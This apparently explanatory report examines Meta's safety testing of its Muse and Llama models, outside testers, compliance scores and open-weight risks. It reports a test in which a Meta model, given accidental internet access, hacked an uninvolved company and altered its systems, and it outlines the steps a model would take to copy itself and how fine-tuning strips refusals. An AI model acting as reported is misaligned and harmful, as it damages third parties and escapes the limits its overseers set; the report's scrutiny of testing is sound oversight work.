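| Scale AI | Its private benchmark | Tested both the model and the assistant in April | Scale's leaderboard and Meta's reports |
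| Gray Swan | Its private benchmark | Tested Muse Spark 1.1 before launch | Meta's report |
| Apollo Research | Its private scenarios | Could examine the model's reasoning | Meta's report |
| Irregular | Its private challenges | Ran tests in its own environment | Irregular's website and Meta's reports |

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The break-in happened during a test involving Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (The Information), Mann cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had made changes inside the hacked company's systems. Meta's statement, as quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), referred only to "one of our models".

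Meta blamed Irregular for a configuration error that accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular did not dispute that its test environment was faulty. It told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". By Meta's and Irregular's accounts, the model did not break out of the sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, because it already had internet access. It then attacked a company that had no part in the test.

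Irregular called the attack unsophisticated, which is consistent with its earlier conclusion about the model's abilities. A model that fails at long, complex operations can still break into a poorly protected system. The incident exposed that risk, which a score on those operations doesn't measure.

Irregular tested Muse Spark 1.1 before the public release, and its results were online on launch day. Neither company gave a date for the breach in the statements that Reuters quoted. If it happened in the same round of tests, Meta may have released the model before anyone noticed the breach, or it may have known and waited almost a month to disclose it. Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked Meta to provide, by 7 September, a timeline that would settle this, the full instructions given to the model, and an explanation of whether Meta staff had watched the tests in real time.

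The incident also showed how much the industry depends on a few testers. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such incidents. The same report linked Irregular to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A specialist firm provides skills a developer may not have, but when four rivals use the same firm, one mistake in its set-up can affect them all.

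### Access for governments

A government institute could avoid some of these conflicts of interest because it would not depend on Meta for income. The American AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements for early access to models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It is unclear whether that institute, its successor or its British counterpart has tested a Meta model before release, or on what terms. Meta borrowed the set-up for one of its DNA-analysis tests from the American and British institutes' pre-deployment work in 2024, but ran the test itself.

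In August 2026 the White House invited Meta and other leading developers to discuss a new voluntary framework for testing advanced models' cyber abilities. Officials told the companies that the planned tests would not apply to open-weight models, and Reuters gave Llama as an example. If Meta took part, the framework could therefore cover Muse Spark but not the open-weight Muse Glimmer.

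## What do outside assessors find missing, especially in models anyone can download?

Meta met 20 of the 30 criteria that Wang and colleagues used to score 16 companies on the White House commitments. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the commitments, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming. Meta's score of 66.7% was level with Amazon's and above the average of 52%, but below those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The paper also reports a score of 63% for Meta, which is the average of its marks on the eight commitments, weighted equally.

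Six of the criteria bear directly on red-teaming and its results:

| Criterion | Meta's mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Pass | Meta's own teams covered misuse, societal risks and national security |
| External red-teaming | Pass | Meta took part in the DEF CON event and worked with outside experts |
| Coverage of all five risk areas | Fail | No evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use |
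| Publishing safety evaluations | Pass | The Llama 3.3 model card covers cybersecurity, child safety and weapons |
| Publishing adversarial test results | Fail | The card describes methods but gives no results |
| Reporting on societal risks | Fail | The card does not cover fairness or bias |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed on internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and coverage.

### How much the marks reveal

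A pass means the researchers found a company document showing that the company had done what the criterion describes, not that it had done it well. Meta's pass on external red-teaming rests partly on DEF CON, which took place long before Meta released Llama 3.3, the model the researchers treated as its flagship. Meta could pass without anyone learning how its model had performed at the event. Stability AI, best known for image generators, passed based on DEF CON alone.

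Meta also earned a mark for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, because it covers the company's language models. But Transformer found in 2024 that the bounty did not pay for reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or of cases where a model helps with misuse, both of which red-teamers look for.

A failing score can also mislead, because the researchers counted only what companies published about themselves, not press reports, leaks or outside analysis. Most of the commitments don't require companies to publish anything, so a company may have done the work without saying so. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the score covers neither Llama 4 nor the Muse models.

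Many marks were close judgements. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each passed a random half of the items would agree about half the time. The team settled the other 117 marks by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Each mark is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Meta's lead over the average is about four marks.

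### Tool use and self-replication

The study was half wrong to fail Meta on coverage. It cites a 2023 Meta document for its finding that Meta had not tested tool use, but Meta's Llama 3 paper, published five months before the study's cut-off date, describes red-teaming of tool use.

Correcting that error would not change the mark, because a pass required coverage of all five areas and Meta had not tested for self-replication.

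The autonomous cyber tests that Meta pointed to instead only partly substitute for a test of self-replication. To copy itself, a model has to obtain its own weights, find a computer large enough to run them and start the copy. Hacking skill helps if the weights or the computer belong to someone else. But a model that already has legitimate access to a suitable server might not need to hack anything, so a poor score on a hacking test would not rule out self-replication.

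The gap also matters more for an open-weight model like Llama than for a closed one. A closed model would have to get its weights off its developer's servers, which is probably the hardest step, while an open-weight model could download its own from a public website. Apollo Research's later test of Muse Spark only partly fills the gap.

Like Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost the coverage mark partly over self-replication. Anthropic passed, although the reason given for its mark mentions neither self-replication nor tool use. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication, so they may have read more widely for some companies than for others.

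### Missing results and a vague standard

The fail on adversarial test results is harder to dispute. Meta published attack success rates for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but its model card for Llama 3.3 described the test methods without giving the results. The sixth commitment calls for a report on every significant new model within scope, so the Llama 3.1 figures are a poor substitute.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-policy advocacy group, made a similar complaint about AI companies in general. "We don't actually know the results of their red teaming," Fergusson told Transformer, adding that outsiders also didn't know exactly what the companies were testing for. This fairly described Meta's weapons tests on Llama 2, but it fits the fuller Muse Spark report less well.

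The commitments set no minimum amount of testing, so even with fuller reporting nobody could say how much is enough. HandshakeAI's 149 hours on Muse Spark and a year's work by a hundred specialists would both count as external red-teaming. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report publicly, for example six months after signing, on what they have changed because of the commitments.

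Journalists at MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions by asking the seven original signatories, for the pledge's first anniversary, how they had addressed each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalists found more evidence of red-teaming and safety research than of public reporting, information sharing and rewards for outsiders who find faults. Because the journalists relied on brief replies from the companies, their findings only modestly support the scoring study.

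Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader check, covering how companies build their models and how people use them as well as the risks. For the December 2025 edition, Meta was one of seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team prepared the reports for six others, including Anthropic. Meta's report was on Llama 4, so this edition does not reflect the company's later, fuller reporting on the Muse models.

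### What changes when anyone can download a model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can keep fixing it after launch, filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses that control over copies that others download and run. Meta cannot recall a released model, the person running it can leave the filters off, and fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. "Uncensored" versions of Llama 2 were circulating soon after its release.

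A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, it is more important to know how much the model could help if it stopped refusing. A model that refused every request in Meta's tests might still contain knowledge useful to someone building a weapon.

Meta's Llama 3 uplift studies come closer to answering this because they measured what people achieved with the model's help. However, the model's refusals may have held back participants in the chemical and biological study. The result also applies only to the model as Meta trained it, and further training on specialist material could make a copy more capable.

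OpenAI tested this possibility in 2025 by maliciously fine-tuning versions of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares these versions with other open and closed models. It reports that they did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" capability level for biological risk.

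This test is much more informative about an open release than a refusal rate, because it accounts for people trying to make the model dangerous. If a well-equipped developer cannot push its own model past a danger threshold, most attackers probably can't either. But OpenAI ran the test itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The result also reflects the training methods and tools of 2025, and people can keep a downloaded model and apply better methods to it years later.

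### Meta's case for open weights

Meta's uplift studies rest on the idea that a model's risk depends on what it adds to the resources people already have, such as the internet. This comparison is sensible, because a model that repeats a dangerous fact from the first page of a web search adds little risk.

The same reasoning applies to rival models, such as the open-weight one that roughly matched Muse Spark in Meta's weapons tests. Withholding Meta's model achieves less if an equally capable one is already available. China has also embraced open weights, and researchers think this is narrowing its capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

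But the argument works only for models that are no more capable than those people can already download, and Meta advertises its newest open-weight model as the most capable yet from an American company. It also lets risk accumulate across releases, because each developer can say that its own adds little beyond the last, even if together they add a great deal.

Meta also publishes protective tools, including Prompt Guard and Llama Guard, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Wang and colleagues considered such tools when they gave Meta a pass for advancing safety research. The tools help businesses that want a safe product but might not be able to build their own filter.

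Filters such as Llama Guard do little against someone who wants the harmful answer, because the person running the model decides whether to run the filter as well. Meta included Llama Guard when it compared the safety of Llama 3.1 405B with that of two competitors, so a user who leaves it out has a less protected system than the one Meta tested.

The company's third argument is that openness allows a wide community to find and fix vulnerabilities. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, run automated attacks on it without asking permission and publish whatever they find, which is rarely possible with a closed one. HandshakeAI could do none of these things when it tested Muse Spark before release.

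Community testing can make the next model safer and protect honest users of the current one, but it cannot remove a dangerous ability from weights that people already have. Users of ordinary open-source software usually install security fixes because they want the software to be secure, but someone using a model to plan a crime benefits from the flaw and can keep the old version.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has since made a broader argument about power in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the view that AI is safe only if control is extremely concentrated. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Zuckerberg warned that outcomes would be worse for everyone else if a few people, businesses or governments controlled superintelligence.

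This is a serious reason to release weights, but a company could accept it fully and still check what a modified copy can do before releasing them. Wide distribution gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and whether that makes people safer depends on which side gains more. In biology, attackers may well gain more, because defenders need time to develop and distribute a vaccine however good the software is.

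### From closed weights back to open ones

Meta briefly avoided these problems by keeping Muse Spark's weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (April 2026) described the launch as a clean break from the Llama line, but Zuckerberg also promised new open-source models.

Closed models carry a different risk, which is that someone could steal their weights. Wang and colleagues gave Meta zero out of three for the security of its model weights. They found that Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it did. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. Still, theft became a more serious risk with Muse Spark than it had been with Llama models, where a thief would only have got early access to something Meta planned to give away. Meta could not rule out that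 Muse Spark would be "high risk" without safeguards, and stolen weights would have put it into circulation.

Meta resumed its open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Publishing them might not have freed Meta from the European Union's testing duties, since the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

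On 15 October Meta published the weights of a slightly older model, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, and people can run it at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Software support for fine-tuning arrived the same day, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains.

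The release undercuts two parts of Meta's earlier safety case for the Muse Spark family. In April, Meta chose not to test malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) also concluded that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own product. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's servers and do not protect a copy that someone runs on their own computer.

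Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open further safety training because its weights are open, and that the model met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The extra training should make the released version harder to misuse, but fine-tuning can remove this kind of protection. The model could still be safe to release if its underlying abilities fall below Meta's danger thresholds, or if a modified copy would add little to what other open-weight models already offer. A test like OpenAI's could help establish either. Meta's announcement does not mention such a test. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".
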